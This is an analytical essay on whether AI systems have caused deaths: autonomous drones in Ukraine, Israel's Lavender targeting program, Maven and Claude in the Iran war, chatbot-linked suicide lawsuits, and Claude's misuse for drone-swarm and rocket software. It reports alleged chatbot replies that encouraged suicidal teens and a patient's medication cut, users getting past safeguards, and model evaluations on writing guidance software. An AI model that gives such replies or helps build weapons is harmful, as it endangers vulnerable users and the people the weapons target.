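In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI assistance, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense reported in March 2025 that the army wanted to raise the share to at least half, and called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That estimate looks far too high, because if half of the drones hit three or four times as often and the other half didn't change, total hits would rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

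Even so, terminal guidance has probably killed many more people than drones that choose their own targets. If all 10,000 of those drones flew and the CSIS rates are right, the software added between 5,000 and 7,000 hits. If the real gain was only a tenth of that, one fatal hit in a hundred would still match the five deaths reported in the two attacks near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia. Deaths from terminal guidance are good evidence that AI contributes to killing in this war, but not that it kills without approval, because a pilot picked each target.

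Engineers are also increasing the gap between a person's choice of target and the strike. In a trial in western Ukraine, a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car, and a cheaper attack drone used the pictures to find the car by itself. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera, and the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes before recovering. A person had still chosen the car, but a drone that flies a hundred kilometres on its own could arrive long after anyone last checked who was near the target.

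Very few drones choose their own targets. The CSIS study said that true autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", and the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* also found only limited uses of machine learning, such as terminal guidance. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software could tell a tank from a person but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Andriy Chulyk, who co-founded another guidance company, said his firm wasn't pursuing full autonomy, since Tesla had worked on self-driving for ten years without making a product "that a person can be sure of". His comparison applies only to makers who need that certainty, and the drones near Bakhmut were reportedly instructed to attack everything.

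### The test near Bakhmut

The story of the Bakhmut test comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who told it to New Scientist. The magazine published it in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, he was speaking at a Ukrainian embassy press event. *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, by craigssmith, describes him as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur with a drone startup.

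Kokhanovskyy said that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters had flown to the front line and switched to a "Terminator Mode", in which they searched a set area and attacked whatever they found. They had no video feed or any other link, so nobody could watch them or call them back. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that two Russian soldiers died, and Toggweiler's *Ukraine* adds that a truck was destroyed.

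If this is accurate, the drones were autonomous weapons by the Pentagon's definition. People chose the area and the launch time, but they didn't select a particular soldier or group of soldiers. The software had to detect people and vehicles, but it didn't have to tell one side from the other.

Very little supports the story beyond Kokhanovskyy's word. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that dead soldiers and wrecked equipment were found in the area afterwards, but that claim also comes from the developers. Even if it is true, shells, mines and piloted drones were also killing soldiers around Bakhmut. Without video, someone would have to examine the body and the wreckage beside it to tell which weapon had killed a soldier. The reports don't seem to include pictures of the strikes, the names of the dead or an exact date.

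The year of the test is also uncertain. AVbrief puts it in 2024, but Сизов puts it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023. The discrepancy may be a reporter's mistake, and it doesn't mean that Kokhanovskyy made the story up. A military record or a dated video would settle the date, but neither has become public.

He also has a commercial interest in the story. He is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that need a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and a reputation for deadly software could help him sell it. But if he had invented the story, he would probably have claimed a better result. Killing two men and wrecking a truck with ten drones is not obviously better than what ten piloted drones would do. The result also doesn't support his boast that "everything" in the area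 would be dead, because nobody knows how many people there survived.

The claim is technically plausible. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy would already be feasible in one-off demonstrations, although he saw no sign of "massive deployment". This fits Kokhanovskyy's account of a test that his company hadn't repeated. Сизов reports that such technology is still debated and not widely used. One likely reason is that drones that attack everyone they see would also attack Ukrainians. A commander could use them only where he was certain there were no civilians or troops of his own, but the front line around Bakhmut moved often.

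A test of this kind probably happened, but the two deaths remain unproven. Many headlines were more confident. Wilkins, in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, wrote of the "first confirmed death" by such a weapon, although the only confirmation was the drone maker's own statement. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) more carefully presented the story as a manufacturer's claim. Small Wars Journal wrote that the manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, but added "If true" two paragraphs later.

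### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

There is more evidence for the Russian attack because some of the drones used in such attacks failed to explode and Ukrainians could take them apart. On 6 July 2026, a small winged drone blew up near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). On 24 August, The New York Times published its investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the people who had examined the wreckage.

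Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of that investigation, explains how these experts think the drones work. Before launch, an operator programs a drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. As it gets close, it looks for a kind of object its makers have trained it to recognise, apparently propane tanks in this case, and picks one to hit. The drone in Zaporizhzhia failed to get round a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded before reaching the tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that civilians were sheltering close by.

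The experts had several reasons for thinking that nobody was flying the drone that killed the three people. The drones they examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. This is good evidence that no pilot was steering by radio at the end, but it doesn't show that the drone chose a target, because a missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't transmit radio signals either.

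Investigators also found small commercial computers inside the drones. The New York Times sent photographs of them to the American chip company Nvidia, which confirmed that it had made the computers. Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding the same product in a Russian cruise missile in August. A computer of this kind can run software that recognises objects, but it can also do the simpler job of keeping a drone on course by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Finding one in a weapon therefore shows that the weapon could have picked its own target, but not that it did.

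The files on the computer are much better evidence. They were unencrypted, so the investigators could view the stored terrain images and read the code. They said the code listed the kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack. Software that only followed a route would not need such a list.

It is less clear which drone those files came from. Yildirim (2026) writes in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* that officials recovered a computer from the debris of the drone that killed the three people. The Insider says the computers were in the wreckage of "other Russian drones". Meduza attributes the readable files to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone doesn't appear in the New York Times article. Officials showed the reporters two drones, and the reporters photographed the computer in each.

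The case may therefore depend partly on the assumption that the fatal drone was like the others. This is reasonable because Ukraine says Russia had been sending similar drones at the city since May, and because Ukrainians had found wreckage with a camera, a computer and no antenna before 6 July. But it is weaker evidence than the fatal drone's own files would be, since Russia could have sent drones with different software in the same group, or used some of them only to distract the defenders.

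Most of the evidence also comes from the Ukrainian side. Reporters saw two of the computers and Nvidia identified them, but the published accounts don't mention anyone outside Ukraine examining the code. Russia hasn't publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Yildirim. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency's report, says only that the Ukrainians believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target.

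### What the software chose, and what killed the three people

If the investigators are right, the drone was looking for propane tanks and missed, although the headline *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) suggests that it chose the victims. The software may have recognised a tank correctly but failed to fly the drone there without hitting anything, or it may not have found a tank before the drone reached the wall. The crash doesn't show which happened, because a drone could hit the same wall after locking onto a tank behind the building or after flying off course.

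Human pilots also crash drones into walls, so these deaths are not clear evidence that attacks endanger bystanders more when software chooses the target. Having a person approve the final dive might not have saved anyone either. The Russian operators had sent an explosive to a petrol station in a city, where they could expect to find civilians, so they would presumably have approved an attack on its propane tanks. More people might have died if the drone had hit the tanks.

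The published accounts also don't settle whether the drone was "fully autonomous", despite the headlines. The propane tanks at one particular petrol station could count as a specific group of targets selected by the operator, which would make the drone only semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms. If it would have dived at any suitable container it saw on the way, the operator had selected only a type of object, and the drone was autonomous. The accounts do show that it had no human in the loop, because nobody could approve or stop the attack once it was close.

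Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that this creates a gap in the law, because international criminal law generally requires intent connected to a specific attack, and the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He may well be right about a commander whose drone unexpectedly attacks a school bus. But Zaporizhzhia is a poor example, because the operators chose the petrol station themselves, and a prosecutor could ask why they attacked it without knowing anything about the software.

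Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing similar weapons in Russian-occupied Crimea, using AI systems that select targets independently. Meduza says there are no reports of deaths from those attacks, while Yildirim says only that there were no civilian casualties, which does not rule out soldiers' deaths. In 2025, the Kyiv Independent wrote that there was "no chance" of Ukraine letting its long-range drones select their own targets any time soon, because they spend so much time flying over civilians. Crimea is a long way from the Bakhmut front and has cities, so Ukraine seems to have changed its mind quickly, at least for tests.

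### Which attack came first

If both reports are true, the Bakhmut drones did more on their own, because they searched a whole area and their targets included people. The people killed in Zaporizhzhia were bystanders, so only the Bakhmut test would show that software had found and attacked people. But the Bakhmut report depends almost entirely on one man's account, while the evidence from Zaporizhzhia includes named victims, wreckage and readable files.

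Writers have called each attack a first. The Bakhmut attack is usually described as the first time a fully autonomous weapon killed anyone. This is wrong if "autonomous" includes weapons that follow fixed rules, such as the Patriot battery that, by Paul Scharre's account, killed an American pilot in 2003 with no order to fire. The claim is more defensible if it means the first time a weapon using learned software found and killed people as intended. The Kargu-2 drones in Libya would be an earlier case if one killed someone by itself, but nobody has shown that one did.

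Even that narrower claim can cover only what is publicly known. Kokhanovskyy's test went unreported for about two years, and other armies or companies may have kept their own tests secret for longer. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the Bakhmut drones killed people "probably for the first time", but "possibly" would be better because the deaths themselves are uncertain.

The claims about Zaporizhzhia are mostly narrower. According to The Insider, Bondar called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system had caused civilian deaths. Her claim allows for earlier cases that nobody investigated, and it doesn't cover Ukraine's tests or the deaths of soldiers. It is probably correct if the investigators read the evidence properly. Yildirim writes only that the attack "could be" the first reported case in this war of an entirely AI-driven system killing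 civilians.

Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. As worded, this is too broad, because Russian landmines have killed many Ukrainians since 2022 without a person approving each explosion. He presumably meant the first deaths caused by AI.

### A Swedish drone that picked a vehicle

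A less deadly test, flown in January 2026, became public that September. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) describes how a small BAE Systems drone flew over a Swedish range, spotted several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. The software came from Scaleout Systems.

People had drawn the map of where the drone could operate, as Amir (2026) notes in the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. They also set the other limits and pressed the button to start. A pilot stood by with a working connection throughout but never took over, so the test shows that the software could find, rank and attack a vehicle without help. It doesn't show how the drone would behave if somebody jammed its connection or tried to fool its camera. A vehicle in snow may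 also be easier to pick out than one under trees.

It is also a single success, with no published count of failed attempts. BAE's press release about the three-day event in Karlskoga, where about 20 companies took part, didn't mention the strike. That is surprising for a company with a new weapon to promote, though it may have wanted to avoid headlines about killer robots.

Kokhanovskyy said the drones near Bakhmut searched a particular area, so they had a boundary too. In Sweden, the organisers could keep people off the range, and the pilot could have stopped the attack if somebody had walked up to the vehicle. Near Bakhmut nobody was watching, so the people who launched the drones couldn't have known whether one of the soldiers was trying to surrender.

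## Target lists and chatbots: harm through a person who acts

The drones near Bakhmut reportedly needed no human operator after launch. But armies also use programs that only suggest whom or what to bomb, and some families blame chatbots for the suicides of people who confided in them. Whether AI killed anyone in the latter two cases depends largely on how much the person who acted really made the decision.

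### How Lavender scored people

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the Hebrew news site Local Call, describes a program that the Israeli army used in Gaza to list suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The investigation relies on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023.

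According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza, a territory of 2.3 million people, a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army had trained the program on data about known militants, and the program looked for people with similar features. A book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit gives examples of features that such a program could use, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

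The list held about 37,000 names at its peak. A second program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a listed man entered his family's home, and the army usually bombed him there at night. It attacked low-ranking men with unguided bombs, which were cheaper and could bring down the whole building.

The score measured how much someone resembled a militant, not what he had done. Police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives could score highly because of whom they phoned. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers, which would have taught the program to treat their ordinary phone habits as signs of militancy. Another common mistake occurred when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son or brother, who then became the target.

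### What the figures would mean

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the listed names by hand and found that 90 percent belonged to people affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the list for general use. At a 10 percent error rate, the list of 37,000 names would wrongly include about 3,700 people.

That number is a rough estimate. If the sample contained 300 names, the true figure could be from about 2,400 to 5,000 through sampling error alone. The score threshold matters more than sampling error. An officer called B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and people with lower scores are presumably less likely to be militants. If the staff drew their sample under a stricter threshold than the one that produced 37,000 names, more than 10 percent of the full list was wrong. The checkers also could compare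 the names only with the army's own intelligence, and the officers disagreed about who counted as a Hamas operative.

Nobody has published how many of the listed people the army attacked, so 3,700 is not a count of deaths. Wrong names would also explain only a small share of the people killed. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking target, and B. said the limit fell to five for a time. With a 10 percent error rate, 100 of every 1,000 strikes would target wrongly chosen men. If each strike also killed five people at home with the target, the 1,000 strikes would kill another 5,000 people, most of whom would have died even if every name had been right.

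B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The militant groups have no women in their ranks, so B. checked only that the target was a man, which he could usually tell from a recording of the target's voice. This check would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a wrongly listed man.

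### The army's denial

The Israeli army denied using AI to decide who was a militant. It told +972 that its programs were only "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination", that an analyst had to examine each target independently, and that it weighed the expected harm to civilians case by case. It also denied having a kill list of this kind. Fortune (2024) reports that the army described Lavender as simply a database.

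A lecture by an army officer supports some of the story. Speaking at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the officer, who had headed a military data science centre, described a program that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants. He said the army had used it in 2021 and stressed that people made the final decisions. His account makes it hard to believe that Lavender was only a database, but it doesn't show that officers spent 20 seconds on each name in 2023.

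Outsiders can't check that figure or most of the others, because the army hasn't published the list, the sample, or the records of who approved each strike and how long it took. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* says the army didn't answer a letter with detailed questions about its digital tools.

The officers' accounts also differ on how long the mass bombing of low-ranking men lasted. One officer said it stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly began accepting Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war. If both statements are right, automatic approval hardly overlapped with the mass bombing. Another officer said that the army added tens of thousands of names to its tracking programs a few weeks later, which would make the overlap much longer. So even if all six officers were honest, the number of deaths that followed from Lavender's lists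 could be anything from fairly small to many thousands.

They were probably honest about the culture they worked in. Several described their own part in killing civilians, which they had little reason to invent, and B. partly defended the program, saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

### Language models in the Iran war

In 2026, language models, the AI behind chatbots, became part of American targeting in a major war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the software US forces used, Palantir's Maven Smart System. It shows satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence on one screen, where an officer can click to choose a target and a weapon. Maven had included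 Anthropic's language model Claude since late 2024. Commanders could use the combined system to produce ranked lists of targets, such as missile batteries, and then new lists based on damage reports, all within minutes.

It is unclear how much of this Claude did. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* repeats newspaper reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says that Claude scanned and summarised documents, and that language models were far from being able to make targeting decisions. Both accounts may be accurate, since Maven includes much software besides Claude. But even if Claude only summarised documents, a summary that leaves out a crucial detail can affect a strike.

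The Pentagon has since replaced Claude in Maven after a dispute over limits Anthropic wanted on military use. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a senior official as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), a senior Pentagon official said that the military had used Grok in strikes on Iran. Anthropic reported that a user linked to Iran had tried to use Claude to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

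### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and other counts range from 156 to more than 170. Many people blamed AI within days.

The wrong information was much older than the war. The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base, but a fence went up between them some time between 2013 and 2016. By the time of the attack, the school had a painted sports field and pink and blue walls. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled it a military target. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and written a note, but nobody choosing targets saw the note.

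Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and thought AI might have prevented the attack, because software can compare old and new satellite pictures and a simple internet search would have found the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's targeting software displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and officials ignored them to save time.

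A later account, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), is less favourable to the software. It summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which found that Maven had recommended the site for attack and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Pentagon still hadn't published its own findings by late November.

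On this evidence, the mistake came from people and passed through Maven. Nothing published shows that a language model chose the school. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

### Deaths after long conversations with chatbots

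Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, took his own life in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August, his parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide, offered to help with a farewell note and drew him away from his family. By their account, he once wrote that he wanted to leave a sign for his family so that someone would stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave one. They also say that OpenAI's automatic monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued.

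OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around the safeguards. Much of this is compatible with the parents' allegations, since a program that often recommends a helpline can still give a terrible reply to one message.

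In the other well-known case, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, an app that lets users chat with invented people. He had become especially attached to a character based on a queen from the television series *Game of Thrones*. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that the company had designed the app to make children dependent on it, that the characters had held sexual conversations with her son, and that in his last exchange the queen character had urged him to "come home" to her.

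Character Technologies argued that the characters' words were speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case go ahead. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats that November. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide whether the app caused Sewell's death.

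More families have sued since then. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of them, announced three new suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed the same week, with a wider range of complaints. These are allegations by people who want to win in court, usually based on chat records that the public has seen only in part.

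One of the October cases doesn't involve suicide. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine and that she died as a result, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

### How many users are at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the 800 million users ChatGPT had at the time, that is 1.2 million people a week. The estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania is 0.07 percent, and the two groups overlap. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect, and that even an accurate detector may flag more people who aren't in danger than people who are.

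The company also tested a new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded as OpenAI wanted in 91 percent of them, against 77 percent for the previous version. The remaining 9 percent can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million users would get a bad reply, because OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong. Clinicians who judged a separate set of replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so whether a reply meets OpenAI's standard is somewhat debatable.

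We can't tell from these figures whether ChatGPT makes suicide more or less likely. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If 800 million users died at that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many of those people would have used it shortly before they died. A handful of lawsuits is therefore no evidence that chatbots raise the suicide rate. But a 1 percent rise would mean about 720 more deaths a year, and nobody would notice it in national statistics.

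Controlled studies don't settle the matter either. In a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either used a therapy chatbot or were put on a waiting list. Those with the chatbot improved more over four weeks, but researchers were watching the conversations for signs of danger. In another 2025 study, Fang and colleagues followed 981 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3 percent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. None of these studies was nearly large enough to measure deaths.

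### What it means to cause a death

Lawyers and ordinary people usually start by asking whether the person would have died anyway. Many of the men on Lavender's list probably would not have, or at least not in that way. Before the war, officers built the case against each senior militant by hand, which they could do for a few dozen people but not for tens of thousands. But the school in Minab had been wrongly labelled for years, so American forces might have bombed it even without Maven, though perhaps later and after a more careful check.

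Nobody can know whether Adam Raine would have died without the chatbot. He had thought about suicide before, and many people with such thoughts never act on them. The most important allegation in the case concerns the chatbot's reply about leaving a sign for his family, because somebody might have stepped in at that moment. If the chat records confirm the reply, it is better evidence that the chatbot contributed to his death than the months of conversation around it.

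It also matters whether the person who acted had a real chance to refuse. B. was formally a human in the loop because he had the authority to reject a name. But he had no information that could have shown him a name was wrong, and his superiors were shouting for more targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* lists such pressure, tiredness and people's tendency to trust a machine's output as likely reasons for hurried reviews.

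American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a free act that ends other people's responsibility, with some exceptions. That makes little sense for a 14-year-old in a crisis, because the crisis affects his ability to choose. It makes no sense for the woman with epilepsy if, as her parents' suit implies, she followed ChatGPT's advice because she thought it was safe. She could have refused it only if she had known enough about her medicine to doubt the advice.

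Foreseeability is easier to judge because there are records of what people knew. If the officers are right, the Israeli army knew from its own sample that one name in ten was wrong. In Minab, the warnings about old intelligence were reportedly on the screen. OpenAI can hardly argue today that it doesn't expect suicidal people to use ChatGPT, since it estimates how many do. But it published that estimate six months after Adam died, so the 377 flagged messages are better evidence of what the company could have known at the time.

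### Whether AI did the killing

The best argument for calling the Gaza strikes killings by AI is that the same people would have died if the army had replaced the officer, B., with a rule that approved every man on the list. If so, the software selected the people who died and B.'s approval was a formality, although the army stressed that people made the decisions.

Experts who spoke to +972 Magazine for a later article argued the opposite. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said that armies' use of these systems comes down to "human decisions". People chose to list low-ranking men, set the threshold, attack them at home and accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each man. They could have reversed any of those choices without changing Lavender's code. Saying that AI killed these families also suits the officers who made those choices, because it shifts blame to a program that no court can try.

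Campbell's side has the better argument about most of the deaths, because the limit on civilian casualties mattered much more than the error rate. The other argument holds up for the men who were wrongly listed, because no person decided that they were militants and the person who approved the strike couldn't have found out that they weren't.

The argument for blaming a chatbot rests on how courts have treated people. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter because she had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide, so words alone can count as killing someone. But Carter knew him, understood what he was about to do and could have called for help. It is disputed whether a chatbot understands anything in that sense, and the company's staff, who would have understood, apparently weren't reading the conversations. In Gaza an officer approved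 every name on the target lists, at least formally, but if the Raines' account is accurate, nobody at OpenAI approved the reply that told their son not to leave a sign.

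## Language models that write weapon software or steer machines

A language model can also contribute to deaths by helping someone build a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes people who used the company's model Claude for this. Six of its cases involve conventional weapons: three from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen.

Outsiders can't check most of these accounts because only Anthropic and its users have seen the conversations they are based on. The company has some reason to make its models look powerful and its investigators look good. But it admits that its safeguards let some of the requests through, and it had little reason to make that up.

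### The Russian drone swarm

In mid-May 2026, a small team in Russia began using Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The drones were meant to coordinate, find targets, steer into them and decide when to explode. A small language model on board would choose whether to attack, keep watching or go home. Nobody would have to approve an attack, and "person" was one of the target types the software could select. The finished drones would have been autonomous weapons by the Pentagon's definition.

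The team used combat footage from Ukraine to train software to classify what it detected as "enemy" or "friendly", and set it to spare Russian equipment. Anthropic doesn't mention a category for civilians. The planned missions included front-line cities in Ukraine, where many of the people a drone detected might be neither. If the software had only those two labels, it would have had to classify each civilian as one or the other.

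The developers tested the swarm in simulation. They also loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, which can show that the code runs on the hardware but not that a drone can fly or hit anything. Anthropic does not report that any drone flew or attacked anyone. The swarm is mainly evidence about who might try to build such weapons. The drones that reportedly killed people near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia are much better evidence of what the weapons can do.

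Anthropic thinks the developers were freelancers who took both civilian and military work, not employees of a Russian state body. It linked nine accounts to them, and eight of these were used only for ordinary freelance jobs. The team seemed to have ties to a regional university. The developers said they were funded by Russia's Defence Ministry and two state technology programmes, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. If that is true, they were less independent than the word "freelance" suggests. But they may have exaggerated their connections, as people looking for work often do.

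### The rocket in Yemen

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to work on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of other missiles. The group got as far as a launch. According to Anthropic, Claude took the place of human software engineers. The group ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all.

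The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since within hours members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic doesn't give the cause, which could have been Claude's code, the motor or a badly fitted part. One failed launch is therefore weak evidence that the code was bad, and experienced rocket companies lose many of their first rockets too. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon.

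Anthropic says that in all four cases where people used Claude to develop weapons, they already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. Anthropic doesn't name the Yemeni group, but the Houthi movement has controlled most of northern Yemen for years and has fired long-range missiles at Israel. The Yemeni case therefore doesn't show that Claude can enable an ordinary person to build missiles. Banning the accounts may not have stopped the work, since the group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

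### What coding help changes

AI's clearest effect is to reduce the number of programmers needed. Anthropic hasn't measured how much time either group saved, but it ran a small experiment on a harmless task, *Project Fetch* (2025). Eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams and programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with Claude finished more of the tasks and took about half as long. With only two teams, luck or talent could explain some of the difference.

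Halving the programming time doesn't halve the time it takes to build a weapon. Let s be the share of a project's time that goes into software, and let k be how many times faster AI makes that part. The project then takes this fraction of its original time:

T = (1 − s) + s / k

AI coding help should matter most where the builder can buy a machine that already works, because software is then a larger share of the work. Suppose someone buys finished drones, so that software is 80 percent of the work. If AI makes the software work ten times faster, the project takes 28 percent as long as before. If software is a third of the work and AI doubles its speed, the project still takes 83 percent as long, and even if AI wrote all the software instantly, two thirds of the time would remain. Nobody has published these shares for the swarm or the rocket, but rocket builders presumably spend more of their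 time on hardware.

The formula also assumes that the builders could have written the software themselves, given enough time. AI may let a group with no capable programmer start a project it could not have attempted before. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that people who could write guidance software used to be scarce and expensive, and that AI will let more groups develop precise weapons, although materials and manufacturing equipment will still limit them for now.

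Testing remains slow too. Claude may help explain a failed launch within hours, but the next launch needs another rocket and somewhere to fire it. A weapon maker also has to obtain explosives and avoid being killed by them. Language models can help a little with supply, though someone still has to agree to sell the goods and ship them. In one of the Russian cases, a man who described himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for suppliers and draft purchasing documents for goods with both civilian and military uses.

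### How well models write guidance software

Anthropic also tested whether models could write software to fly a simulated drone into a vehicle. A model got 12 launches in each trial. After each launch, it received the kind of information a human engineer would collect from a test flight and could revise its code.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, hit a parked, brightly coloured car in 80 percent of its launches and a car moving at road speed in 47 percent. Across all nine levels of difficulty, it hit the target in 20 percent of 540 launches. None of the five models could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. These figures are rough because the 60 launches at each level came from only five separate trials.

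These results may understate how good the finished software was, since they include early launches with code the model hadn't yet corrected. But the simulated scenery was much simpler than a real landscape, and software usually performs somewhat worse on a real machine than in simulation.

The test also didn't require the software to identify a military target, which is the hardest part of using a weapon lawfully. Anthropic marked the vehicle in the first picture, so the software only had to track it and steer. This is terminal guidance, which many drones in Ukraine already have. The results don't show that a model can write software to tell an army truck from a delivery van.

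Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, hit the parked car in only 15 percent of launches. It did better at the easier task of dropping weights on a stationary target, coming within five metres on 83 percent of flights. Because people can run Kimi K3 on their own computers, nobody can withdraw it from those who misuse it, whereas Anthropic can ban people who misuse Claude. Anthropic's warnings about downloadable models deserve some suspicion, since it sells access to its own models and might benefit if governments restricted downloadable ones. But the results are also unflattering to Anthropic, which says it wants to prevent such uses, because its own models did better on most of these tests.

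### Robots that take orders from language models

Language models can also control machines more directly. In many experimental robots, a model receives an instruction and a picture of the room and chooses the next action, and other software then moves the motors. The first safeguard against a harmful instruction is that the model may refuse it.

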